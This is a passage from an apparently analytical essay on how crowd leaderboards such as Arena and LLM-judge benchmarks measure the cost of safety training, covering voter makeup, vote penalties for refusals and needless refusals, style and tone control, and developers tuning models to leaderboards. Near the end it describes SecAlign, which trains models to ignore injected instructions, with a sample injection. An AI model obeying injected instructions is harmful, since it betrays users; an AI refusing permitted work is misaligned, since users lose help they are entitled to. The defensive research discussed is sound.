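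English made up 77% of conversations in the early data and 53% in Caoui's data. The mix of languages could affect votes on cautious answers, because Japanese speakers in Rathi and colleagues' experiment relied on hedged answers more readily in Japanese than in English.

Caoui suspects that such a technical crowd notices small differences that most people would miss, so its votes would overstate the strength of the general public's preferences. Early evidence on factual errors suggests the opposite. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students fact-check the answers in a sample of 160 comparisons and vote again without knowing which models had written them. The table converts the resulting win rates into Arena points.

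| GPT-4-Turbo's lead over | Arena voters | First checker | Second checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 254 | 370 | 329 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 203 | 269 | 370 |

The lead among voters was 55% to 77% as large as the lead among checkers. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. If small gaps shrink in the same proportion, an ability loss that careful checkers would put at 30 points would lower a model's Arena score by only 16 to 23. The sample was small and the models are old, but an arena score could plausibly understate damage to a model's accuracy while overstating how much a refusal matters.

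Since September 2025, Arena has also dropped votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous, to get rid of arbitrary votes. Chiang and colleagues' early version of this filter compared each person's votes with past votes on the same pairs of models, and in a small test it wrongly flagged one of 25 ordinary users. Someone with sincere but unusual tastes, such as a strong preference for cautious models, would be more likely to be removed than someone who usually votes with the majority.

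### One voter's ranking against the crowd's

If voters differ a great deal, an average cost of safety training may describe very few of them. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) looked for such differences in an early Arena release. They ranked the models separately for each of the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had voted in at least 25 comparisons, and compared each ranking with the one from everybody's votes.

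Gârbacea and colleagues compared each person's ranking with the crowd's using two rating methods. The average rank correlation was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores, which is practically no relationship, and 0.43 with Elo ratings. They conclude that the overall ranking fails to reflect most users' preferences, and suggest that the Bradley–Terry model is more sensitive to individual taste.

A simpler explanation is that each person cast too few votes. The average user in the sample wrote 59 different prompts, and the data covered 20 models, so each model appeared about six times per user. With six comparisons, the standard error on an evenly matched model's win rate is about 20 percentage points, or roughly 140 Arena points. Even a person who agreed with the crowd about everything would therefore get a ranking very different from the crowd's. Having so few votes distorts Bradley–Terry rankings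 most, because a model that wins both of its only two votes gets an unlimited score and ranks at the top. Elo starts every model at 1,000 and moves it by at most 32 points per vote, so a few lucky early wins distort the ranking less. Both correlations came from the same votes, so the gap between 0.04 and 0.43 must come from the calculation.

People's tastes surely differ, but these correlations don't show by how much. A fair baseline would be simulated voters who all share the crowd's tastes and cast as few votes as the real voters.

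Gârbacea and colleagues also found that the 115 people differed in how they wrote and in how wide a range of topics they asked about. The researchers report that topic and style together help predict how a person ranks the models. Their prediction model had 778 inputs for only 115 people, so it could easily pick up chance patterns, although they did set some users aside to check it. If the result holds up, some of the disagreement between voters comes from their prompts rather than their taste. Two people with identical standards will rank models differently if one asks for Python code and the other for poems. Similarly, a security engineer may find a newly cautious model far worse while a novelist notices no change.

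### Panels that know their voters

Three other projects collect votes or ratings from people whose background they know.

| Project | Who takes part | What they ask |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL Showdown | Registered users of Scale AI's chat application, worldwide | Whatever they were already chatting about |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 paid participants in the US and UK | A topic of their choice, for at least three messages |
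| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants born in 75 countries | Six conversations: two on anything, two on their values, two on a controversy |

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an application that occasionally interrupts a chat to offer a comparison between the model in use and a rival. Scale AI verifies its users and allows one account each. Their median age is 31, only 7.4% are 55 or older, and 88.6% have a college degree. About a third live in Asia and a quarter in North America. People who made fewer than 20 comparisons account for 95.3% of the total, so no small group of enthusiasts dominates the results. This is probably the best available picture of who takes part in an arena, though Arena's own users may differ.

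*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project of Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. HUMAINE recruited participants by age, ethnicity and politics and weighted the results to match the census. Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. Between the same age groups in Britain, it fell from second to tenth. A crowd as young as Scale AI's could therefore produce a noticeably different ranking from the general public's.

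The size of the effect is hard to judge from ranks because many of the 28 models had nearly equal scores, so a small change in score could move a model several places. The rating model has terms for age, ethnicity and politics but none for topic. Kirk and colleagues found that older people were more likely to talk about elections and travel, so part of the age effect in HUMAINE may come from what people of different ages discuss.

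HUMAINE is also the only one of the three with a separate vote on safety. After each conversation, participants picked a winner on each of four qualities, including "Trust, Ethics & Safety", and then an overall winner. Ties made up 65% of the votes on safety, compared with 10% of the votes for overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may behave alike on safety, or that ordinary conversations may seldom reveal the difference. The second explanation seems likely, because a language model judged that 92.6% of the conversations had achieved their purpose, so refusals were probably rare. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing such qualities with sensitive topics and requests for high-stakes advice.

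PRISM is more relevant to refusals because Kirk and colleagues asked participants to discuss controversial topics. Participants rated up to four answers to their opening message on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Refusals scored lower, and the drop was larger than for answers containing a phrase such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". These and other features of the text, such as length and formatting, together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

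The rankings in PRISM changed with the kind of conversation and the participants' region. Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, did well in free conversations and badly in controversial ones, while a small open model called Zephyr did the opposite. Claude 2 may have declined to discuss controversies or may have discussed them poorly, and its rank doesn't show which. One Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this is chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave very unstable results.

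None of the three projects seems to have published whether people of different ages, countries or beliefs judge refusals and caution differently, which is the most important question here. Scale AI adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, but not for refusals, and it doesn't share its votes with outsiders. The HUMAINE and PRISM data are public and link each judgement to the rater's profile, so a researcher could label the refusals and estimate how much each group penalizes them.

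The estimates would be rough. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a later HUMAINE release with 174,000 votes. Once 15 models are selected for comparisons between groups, the smallest ethnic group has 1,392 votes. If refusals were as common as in Pasch's Arena data, about 74 of those votes would involve one. That would be enough to estimate the group's average verdict on refusals to within about 7 percentage points either way, which could reveal a large difference from other groups but not a modest one. Refusals are probably rarer in HUMAINE, so the real margin would be wider.

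Even a perfectly measured average would hide disagreement. In PRISM's American sample, the most popular model won only 45% of the four-way comparisons it appeared in. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 randomly chosen people pick one model for everyone. When all 100 were white, the population as a whole was slightly better off than with a representative 100, but people who weren't white were worse off. A developer who tunes a model's caution to the average vote could similarly disadvantage a minority that needs more caution or less.

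### People without a vote

Only the person who asks a question gets to vote on the answers. Even a more representative crowd, with more women or older people, would therefore leave out the people an answer could harm, such as the target of the phishing email in the earlier example.

Voters may not even choose in their own interests. Kirk and colleagues warn that people's preferences can conflict with their wellbeing because they are short-sighted or lack information. They also note that the model one person prefers may be bad for others, and ask whether there should be limits on what counts as legitimate feedback.

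Organisations that build products on a model don't vote as organisations either. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website may want it to decline questions about tax or medicine, because the bank is responsible for bad advice. Some of the refusals that lose votes on Arena would then be a reason for the bank to buy the model. The bank also cares about price, speed and how well the model works with its other software. Caoui notes that Arena's voters choose without facing prices or switching costs, and Chiang and colleagues accept that prompts typed into a public chat page may not reflect how businesses use models. Clinicians have their own sites, but most professions and industries do not.

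For a developer that sells mainly to businesses, then, a drop on Arena may reflect a change that helps sales, because the same caution that could put off consumers could also win business contracts.

### What people ask

The moderation filter flagged 3% of Arena requests in the data up to January 2024, and Arena doesn't seem to have published a newer figure. Using a different measure, Kirk and colleagues put PRISM's toxic content at 0.06%, even though they had invited controversy. PRISM's participants were paid, and an identifier linked everything they wrote to a detailed profile. Many people would be reluctant to type a disreputable request under those conditions. Arena's visitors are anonymous and have no such reason to hold back.

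Newer figures exist for topics. Caoui had a language model sort the English prompts in two Arena releases:

| Topic | June–August 2024 | April–July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 33.1% | 40.5% |
| Writing | 23.3% | 14.1% |
| Practical guidance | 10.1% | 19.0% |
| Coding | 14.0% | 13.1% |
| Maths | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Everything else | 8.3% | 9.3% |

Coding and maths made up 21% of Arena prompts over the two periods. Such prompts were much rarer among ChatGPT users, falling from 12% to 5.1% between 2024 and 2025. Arena's mix of prompts therefore differs from ordinary use, and it also changes over time.

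A shift like this can change how much caution appears to lower a model's win rate. Caoui's analysis shows that voters strongly dislike tentative answers, and a cautious model will probably hedge most when people ask for advice. Suppose a new version wins 45% of votes against its predecessor on practical guidance and 50% on everything else. It would trail by 3.5 points with the 2024 mix and by 6.6 points with the 2025 mix. An observer who saw the gap nearly double might conclude that the developer had made the model more cautious, even though the only change was that people asked for advice more often.

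Arena's own rules can shift the mix of prompts too. In May 2026 it began counting comparisons that interrupt ordinary chats with a single model, and these have longer, harder prompts and more coding. Requests that models refuse probably make up a smaller share of the total as a result, although Arena hasn't said so. Arena also added votes from March to May retrospectively and warned that scores might shift slightly. A model's score could therefore have changed that spring without any change to the model.

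These comparisons come mid-conversation, so they may capture more of the arguing and rephrasing after a refusal that a single exchange leaves out. They also contain no ties, because Arena discards the comparisons that users skip. In Pasch's data, 41% of ethical refusals ended in a tie. If people now skip those comparisons, the refusals that remain in the data are mostly the ones that lost. Removing the ties from Pasch's raw rates increases the penalty from 0.23 to 0.39 of a vote per refusal, even though nobody's opinion of refusals has changed.

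Arena corrects these votes for voters' preference for the left-hand answer, which should cancel out anyway if Arena places models at random. Voters' preference for the company whose model they were already using could more seriously distort an estimate of how much safety training lowers win rates. People who choose to chat with a cautious company's model may be used to its manner, or may have picked it for that reason, and so would judge its new version more kindly than other voters would. Arena corrects for this preference with a single term for all companies and topics, which removes the average advantage but not any extra tolerance for caution among a particular company's users.

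### When people expect a refusal

This section has so far treated the share of risky requests as fixed, but Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, treat it as a result of users' choices. They used Arena data to estimate a model of two linked choices: whether to make a safe or a risky request, and which chatbot gives the best response, given that it might refuse. Someone who expects a refusal may make a safer request or take the original one elsewhere.

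One study finds that proprietary models give better responses and hold larger market shares, but refuse more often than open-source models. Weaker open-source models can therefore win over people with risky requests. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, that advantage would disappear and the market could become more concentrated among proprietary developers. In this account, refusals drive some customers to models that give worse answers, which makes it hard to treat every lost vote as a sign of lower ability.

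It also means a win rate can miss some of the loss from safety training. Suppose 3% of prompts are risky and a new version refuses them all, so it loses about 7 points by the earlier estimate. If two-thirds of the people with risky requests then leave, only about 1% of the remaining prompts are risky, and the measured loss shrinks to about 2 points.

A single developer would rarely see this on Arena. Users don't know which two of several hundred models they will get, so their expectations depend on how often models refuse in general. Arena is also a comparatively good place to try a risky request, because each prompt goes to two models. If models each refused half of such requests independently, a user would get an answer 50% of the time from one model and 75% of the time from a pair. Real models often refuse the same requests, so the advantage is smaller, but it may still lead users to bring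 more risky requests to Arena than to a chatbot they know to be strict.

In the chats that Arena interrupts, the user picked a model by name before writing the first prompt. People with risky requests have reason to pick a permissive model, so the share of risky prompts in votes from these chats depends partly on which permissive models Arena offers.

### The same models with two prompt mixes

An invented example shows how much the mix can matter. The old version of a model answers every risky request and the new version refuses them all. Each refusal costs 0.35 of a vote, so the new version scores 15% on those prompts, with ties counting half. If s is the share of risky prompts and w the new version's win rate on all the others, its overall win rate is

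(1 − s)w + 0.15s

The table shows how many points the new version leads or trails by when 3% of prompts are risky, as in Arena's early data, and when 20% are, as might be the case on a site popular with people looking for uncensored models.

| Risky prompts | New version equally good on other prompts (w = 50%) | New version slightly better on other prompts (w = 52%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −7 | +6 |
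| 20% | −49 | −38 |

Neither version changes between the rows. In the first column, the supposed cost of safety training rises from 7 points to 49 because the users and their requests differ. In the second column, the new version is better on everything it answers, yet the first site ranks it above its predecessor and the second site ranks it well below. The two versions tie when about 5.4% of prompts are risky. A cost quoted in points is incomplete without the prompt mix, which determines whether that cost is positive or negative.

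Reweighting the votes to a common mix of prompts would remove part of this difference. For this reason, Caoui considers an unusual mix of prompts a less serious problem than unusual voters, and adjusts the Arena data to match what ChatGPT's users ask. But the example assumes that both crowds mind a refusal equally, and people who seek out uncensored models probably mind it more. If each refusal lost 0.45 of a vote on the second site, the 49 points would become 63, and reweighting the prompts would not correct for that stronger dislike of refusals.

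Separating the effect of who votes from the effect of what they ask would require giving the same prompts to both groups of voters. In PRISM, some people happened to ask the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people all asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people preferred different answers even when the question was the same. A planned study could give identical requests and answers to people of different ages, countries and beliefs, but they would be judging somebody else's request. Someone who doesn't need the answer loses nothing when a model withholds it, so they may forgive a refusal that the person who asked would have voted down.

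## Length, formatting and tone

Safety training can change how a model writes as well as what it agrees to do. Its answers may become shorter, plainer or less cheerful on every topic, and voters react to all of these changes. Arena tries to keep some of these reactions out of its scores through style control, which estimates the effects of length and formatting separately. Style control incidentally cancels a small part of the penalty for refusals, but it can also hide a real loss of ability.

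### How style control works

The method comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that then ran Arena. The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives each model one number, β, and the log-odds that A beats B are β_A − β_B. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Multiplying them by 400/ln 10, or about 174, turns them into Arena points.) Style control adds a term for each feature of style:

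log-odds = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ measures how strongly voters react to it. The four features are length in tokens (words or pieces of words), headings, bold text and lists. The fit estimates every β and γ together. If long answers win more often than their models' quality would predict, the γ for length goes up, and models that write long answers get less credit for their wins.

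To compute z for length, LMSYS starts with a fraction:

(length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B)

This makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. LMSYS then applies a "normalize" step, which the post doesn't define. It probably divides the fraction by its standard deviation across all pairs, so that one unit of z is a typical difference. LMSYS compares the sizes of the coefficients, which would make little sense without such a step.

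The coefficient for length was 0.249. Multiplying it by 174 gives 43 points per unit of z, so if two models were equally good, an answer one unit longer would win 56% of the time. The coefficients for lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019) convert to 3 to 5 points each.

A coefficient also depends on which other variables are in the fit. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so this coefficient included some of the effect of length.

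### What style control changed

These are the ranks of five models in August 2024, with and without the extra terms:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers fell in the rankings, and two of Anthropic's models rose. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on difficult prompts. Several models shared sixth place because their margins of error overlapped.

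The rise of the Claude models may partly reflect a correction for their caution, since refusals are short and plain. But a model that answers every prompt tersely would also rise, so we can't tell from the ranks how much of the rise comes from caution and how much from terse answers.

Scale AI's arena also uses style control, but it uses the plain difference in tokens instead of a fraction, counts all kinds of formatting together and adds a term for loading time. Before any control, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. With all the controls on, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth. Voters also preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of thought. If safety checks slow a model down, controlling for loading time could lower its score.

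Style may matter most when two models are about equally good, as two versions of the same model often are. Liu (2026) tested this on about 98,000 of the votes Arena released in 2025, using eleven simple features such as word count and bold text. Given a random winning answer and a random losing one, predictions based only on these features identified the winner 65.6% of the time. When the two models' overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, the figure was 58.5%, compared with 53% for predictions based only on which models were competing. Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models.

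The low figure for model identity is almost guaranteed, because Liu paired models with nearly the same win rate. The 58.5% is better evidence that style matters, but it doesn't show that voters are choosing style over substance. Two equally good models will each do better on some prompts than on others, and the better answer may also be the longer one. A refusal by one of the two models would also appear as a difference in length.

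Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, according to its description of its leaderboard data. Style control appears to be the default for text. In August 2025, Arena made the fit without style control the default for search, because style affected votes differently there. Arena's fit also includes the May 2026 corrections for position and company loyalty. Anyone who reports a 30-point drop should therefore specify which version of the ranking it comes from.

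### Tone

Length and formatting leave out tone, which safety training may also change. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended style control to emojis and tone. They had a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, label each chatbot's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, ignoring what the user had written. The new fit gave these coefficients:

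| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Emojis | −0.004 |

With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7, which wrote more neutrally, rose.

Tone appears to matter far less than length in the regression, but its effect on raw win rates is large. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Part of the discrepancy may arise because very positive answers are also longer or come from stronger models, which the regression takes into account. Scaling may also contribute. If Chen and colleagues divided each feature by its standard deviation, a rare tone would get a small coefficient even if it mattered a great deal when it occurred.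 For example, if 2% of answers are negative, the standard deviation of that feature would be about 0.2. A coefficient of −0.043 would then mean that a negative answer loses about 38 rating points in log-odds terms, instead of the 7 that a direct reading suggests.

The researchers' "negative" label includes answers that are slightly dismissive or mildly critical, and their "neutral" label covers calm, factual ones. Most refusals and corrections would probably get one of these two labels. A term for tone would then include some of the voters' dislike of being refused or contradicted, which would be mistaken for a dislike of coldness.

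The effects of tone and refusal on votes are easy to confuse. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that many of these answers were responses to users who had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun, and who preferred a chatbot that did so to one that deflected. The win rates may therefore be another example of voters preferring an answer to a refusal, rather than evidence that they like hostility.

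Chen and colleagues planned to add tone control to every category of the leaderboard. Arena's current FAQ mentions extra terms for style control but not tone. If the default ranking still doesn't control for tone, a model that becomes less warm after training against flattery will lose points for that change.

### A short refusal against a long answer

Style control was not designed to deal with refusals, but it adjusts for them to some extent because they are short. Suppose one model declines in 50 tokens and the other answers in 500. The fraction is

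(50 − 500)/(50 + 500) = −450/550 ≈ −0.82

which is close to its lowest possible value of −1. What this means in points depends on the undefined step. The table uses the 2024 coefficient and gives two versions, one with the fraction as it stands and one with the fraction divided by a standard deviation of 0.3, which is a guess.

| | Fraction as it stands | Fraction divided by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| z for length | −0.82 | −2.73 |
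| Change in log-odds | −0.20 | −0.68 |
| The same in Arena points | −35 | −118 |
| Expected win rate for the refusal, if the models are equal | 45% | 34% |

When a refusal loses, the model's score falls less with style control, because the fit already gives the refusal a less than even chance of winning. Without style control, the predicted chance would be 50%, and the loss would count fully against the model.

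This falls well short of making the score fair. The filtered copy is identical to its twin except that it declines 5% of prompts and wins one in ten of those votes. Without style control, it trails by 14 points. If its refusals and the competing answers have the lengths given above, the length term narrows the gap to about 12 points on the first reading and 8 on the second. A fair measure of ability would show no gap. The formatting terms would narrow it a little further, since most refusals contain no lists or headings, but Pasch still found a large penalty for refusals in a regression that held length equal.

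The adjustment is also flawed because it depends on a response's length, not on whether a refusal was justified. A needless refusal, a justified refusal and a careless answer all get the same relief if each is 50 tokens long. A 200-token refusal that gives reasons and suggests an alternative has a fraction of −0.43, so it gets only about half as much. If voters slightly prefer this fuller refusal, style control cancels part of the model's gain from writing it.

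Two arenas can also treat the same refusal quite differently. On LMSYS's scale, the difference between 50 and 500 tokens is bigger than the difference between 500 and 2,500, which has a value of −0.67. On Scale AI's scale, the first difference is less than a quarter as big as the second.

Refusals probably also affect the length coefficient. They are short and usually lose, so some of the apparent preference for long answers may be a dislike of refusals. LMSYS mentioned that the fit could include common refusal words as another feature. That would help separate the two effects, but it would also remove the average penalty for refusing from every model's score. Needlessly refusing a tenth of all prompts would then do little to lower a model's score, which would mislead anyone choosing a chatbot.

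### When safety training changes the style

Style control makes most sense when the difference in style is unrelated to the question being studied. If one company prefers long answers and another short ones, length is a nuisance when comparing the quality of their models. But when comparing a model before and after safety training, the training may have caused the difference in length. If it did, length is a mediator, meaning that part of the training's effect on votes passes through it, and controlling for length removes that part from the estimate.

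Suppose answers averaged 500 tokens before safety training and 400 after, and the new version scores 30 points lower without style control. The fraction is −100/900, or −0.11. On the two readings above, shorter answers account for about 5 or 16 of the 30 points, so the drop with style control is about 25 or 14 points.

Both the full drop and the smaller one are correct answers to different questions:

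| Question | Which drop to use |
|---|---|
| Do voters like the new version less? | The drop without style control |
| Would they like it less if it wrote at the old length, with the old formatting? | The drop with style control |
| Has the model lost ability? | Neither |

A developer deciding whether to release the new version as is needs the figure in the first row, because users will get the shorter answers. Using that figure to measure ability would count brevity as a loss of skill, even if the model could write 500 tokens when asked.

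The style-controlled drop is often a better guide to ability than the raw drop, but it can understate the loss. LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational and that length can go together with quality. Working through a problem step by step, for example, makes an answer longer and may also make it better. If safety training made a model skip steps in its proofs, voters might rightly prefer the old version, but style control would attribute part of that preference to length.

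Safety training can also make answers longer. If the new version adds 100 tokens of warnings to a 400-token answer, the fraction is +0.11, and the extra length could earn it the same 5 or 16 points. In that case, style control increases the apparent cost of safety training. Whether the larger figure is more accurate depends on whether voters reward the length of a warning. The coefficient comes from answers of all kinds, most of which are longer for other reasons, and voters may well dislike warnings that pad an answer.

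The same problem arises with tone. A model trained to stop flattering people will probably sound less enthusiastic. Controlling for tone would restore some of the votes it loses for that, which is reasonable if the aim is to test whether it can still do algebra. But someone who wanted comfort and got a correct but cold reply has received a worse answer, and a measure of satisfaction should reflect that.

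Arena publishes its ranking with and without style control, so outsiders can at least compare how far a model's score falls in each after safety training. If it falls 30 points in both, differences in length and formatting probably don't explain much. If it falls 30 points without style control and 14 with it, about half of the drop is associated with length and formatting. The remaining 14 points could still come from refusals, tone or lost ability.

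An experiment would be more conclusive than another regression term, and LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. A developer could run one by writing a system prompt that tells the new version to use the old length and formatting, then assigning votes at random between the new version with that prompt and without it. If the lost votes come back, the loss was mostly due to style, and the developer can recover them without changing the safety training. The developer would have to check that the prompt hadn't also made the model less careful, since asking for longer answers might bring back material that the training had taught it to leave out.

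### Comparing different developers' models

Outsiders can't run that experiment. If they instead compare a cautious developer's model with a permissive developer's, the gap in scores will reflect differences in ability, safety training, and how closely each developer has fitted its model to Arena's voters. They can't tell from the gap alone how large each difference is.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such fitting in records of 2 million comparisons and 243 models. They found that some developers had tested many private variants on Arena before choosing one to release. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize, as they acknowledge.

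Singh and colleagues simulated how much a developer gains by releasing the best of several variants, but reported the result inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen this difference arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. Luck alone would produce a gain of roughly that size. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would on average be about 14 points too high.

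Voters do not rate real variants equally, however. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of Cohere's Aya-Vision-32B that the company had considered strong candidates for release. They scored 1,097 and 1,059. Some margins of error exceeded 20 points, so part of the 38-point gap may be luck, but new votes would not remove the rest. Each version did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. A developer's choice between two such candidates could move a score by more than the 30 points in our running example.

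The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a smaller model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. They present this 17-point gap as a conservative estimate of the benefit of multiple submissions. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is right, but a developer can exploit that noise by keeping the better of two scores.

LMArena defended the larger gains by arguing that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is a fair answer for a developer who wants to please Arena's voters, but it doesn't help someone trying to isolate the effect of safety training, because a cautious model and a permissive one may have gone through very different amounts of selection.

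Developers also differ in how much data they get from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while fully open-source models together received 8.9%. LMArena countered that open models accounted for 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues listed models with public weights but undisclosed training separately, at 29.7%. The two groups together come to 38.6%. Because Arena shows leading models more often, developers who are already ahead get more data.

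To test how useful Arena data is for training, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, with different proportions of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o to compare their answers with those of a small Llama model. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
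|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gain in win rate from the first row to the last is equivalent to about 205 points, with no improvement on MMLU. LMArena objected that this was not a test on Arena, since no people voted. The objection is sound, and nobody should expect a 205-point gain on the real leaderboard. The training may also have taught the model useful things that a multiple-choice exam doesn't test. But the experiment shows that training on one kind of prompt can greatly change a preference score while a standard measure of knowledge barely changes.

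The table suggests another way to overestimate how much safety training lowers win rates. The total amount of training was fixed, so each copy that saw less Arena data saw more of something else. If a developer removed Arena data to make room for safety examples, the win rate might fall because of the missing Arena data, regardless of the safety examples' effect. An observer who knew only about the safety training would blame it for the whole drop.

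Movva and colleagues' experiment with a reward model suggests that fitting a model to Arena can also make it less cautious. If so, tuning to Arena and safety training are not separate causes of a difference in win rates between two companies' models.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The clearest known case of tuning to Arena involved Meta, whose Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place in April 2025. The ranking puzzled users because the model didn't seem that good to them. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have used a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one available to the public.

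In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on a software blog, Arena confirmed that the experimental model was customized "to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the public version to the site and announced changes to its policy.

Style explains some of the experimental Maverick's success, since it fell when Chen and colleagues controlled for tone and emojis. It was still popular in later votes. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the leaderboard, includes an example that ranks models without style control, using votes released in July 2025. The experimental Maverick was ninth in that ranking, 57 points behind the leader.

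Suppose Meta had followed its conversation-tuned model with a version that had more safety training and no such tuning. The score would probably have fallen, and the safety training would have seemed to be the cause. Nobody outside Meta could have told how much of the drop came from each change.

Arena's rules now make that substitution harder. A developer who lists a model shortly before its release must confirm in writing that it is identical to the version the public will get, and Arena removes its score if the two turn out to differ. But Arena also gives developers conversation data from their private tests to help improve their models, so a developer can still tune a model for Arena's voters as long as it releases that same model to the public.

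## Language models as judges in place of the crowd

Arena's entry rules shut out most research on robustness fine-tuning, where a team may train a dozen versions of a model and release none. Researchers usually report a win rate from a language-model judge instead. Every version answers the same list of prompts, and another model picks the better answer in each pair. This solves one of Arena's problems, because the prompt mix can't shift between versions, but the result depends on which prompts are on the list and which kinds of answers the judge tends to pick.

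### How AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard work

AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 general instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline model answer each one, and a judge model compares the two answers. In the standard version, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, is both the baseline and the judge. The raw score is the share of instructions on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer.

Because judges tend to favour long answers, AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-corrected score, which works much like Arena's style control. It comes from a regression in which the log-odds that model m beats baseline b on a given prompt are

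(θ_m − θ_b) + φL + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ

The θ terms stand for overall quality. L measures how much longer m's answer is than b's, on a scale that levels off for very large differences, and φ is the effect of length on the judge. The last term accounts for the prompt's difficulty, γ, and how well each model performs on hard prompts. AlpacaEval 2 calculates the corrected score by setting L to zero and averaging the model's chance of winning across prompts. This score estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

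Arena-Hard is the set of 500 difficult Arena prompts that Singh and colleagues used. Many are about programming or other technical subjects. In the standard setup, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge sees each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and chooses one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A "much better" verdict counts as three ordinary wins. A Bradley–Terry model then converts the verdicts into a win rate against the baseline.

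Showing each pair of answers in both orders is a sensible precaution. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found that a small judge model that didn't reason before deciding changed its verdict about one time in six when the two answers switched places.

Researchers often replace the standard judge or baseline. In *Meta-SecAlign*, for example, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) used a later version of GPT-4 Turbo as the AlpacaEval 2 baseline and GPT-4o as the judge, and describe their score as a plain percentage of wins. A score of 44% in their paper therefore can't be compared with a score of 44% from the standard version.

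Chen and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.98 between AlpacaEval 2's ranking of models and Arena's. That is impressive, but it covers models that range from weak to very strong, so it is much weaker evidence that the benchmark can detect a small difference between two versions of the same model.

### A broken agent with a good win rate

Work on SecAlign at Meta shows how much damage a win rate can miss. SecAlign trains models to ignore instructions hidden in documents and web pages. In one training example, the user asks for a recipe, and the attached text contains the word "Omelette" followed by "What are the origins of yoga?" The training favours a reply with the recipe over one about yoga. The original paper, *SecAlign* (2024), used AlpacaEval 2 to check that the model was still useful and reported a negligible loss.

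Chen and colleagues applied the method to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and tested it more widely. In two of their tests, the model acts as an agent, using tools to complete tasks. AgentDojo has 97 such tasks, and WASP has 37 that involve navigating websites. They also measured a second win rate on SEP, using about 9,100 prompts and a small Llama model as the baseline.

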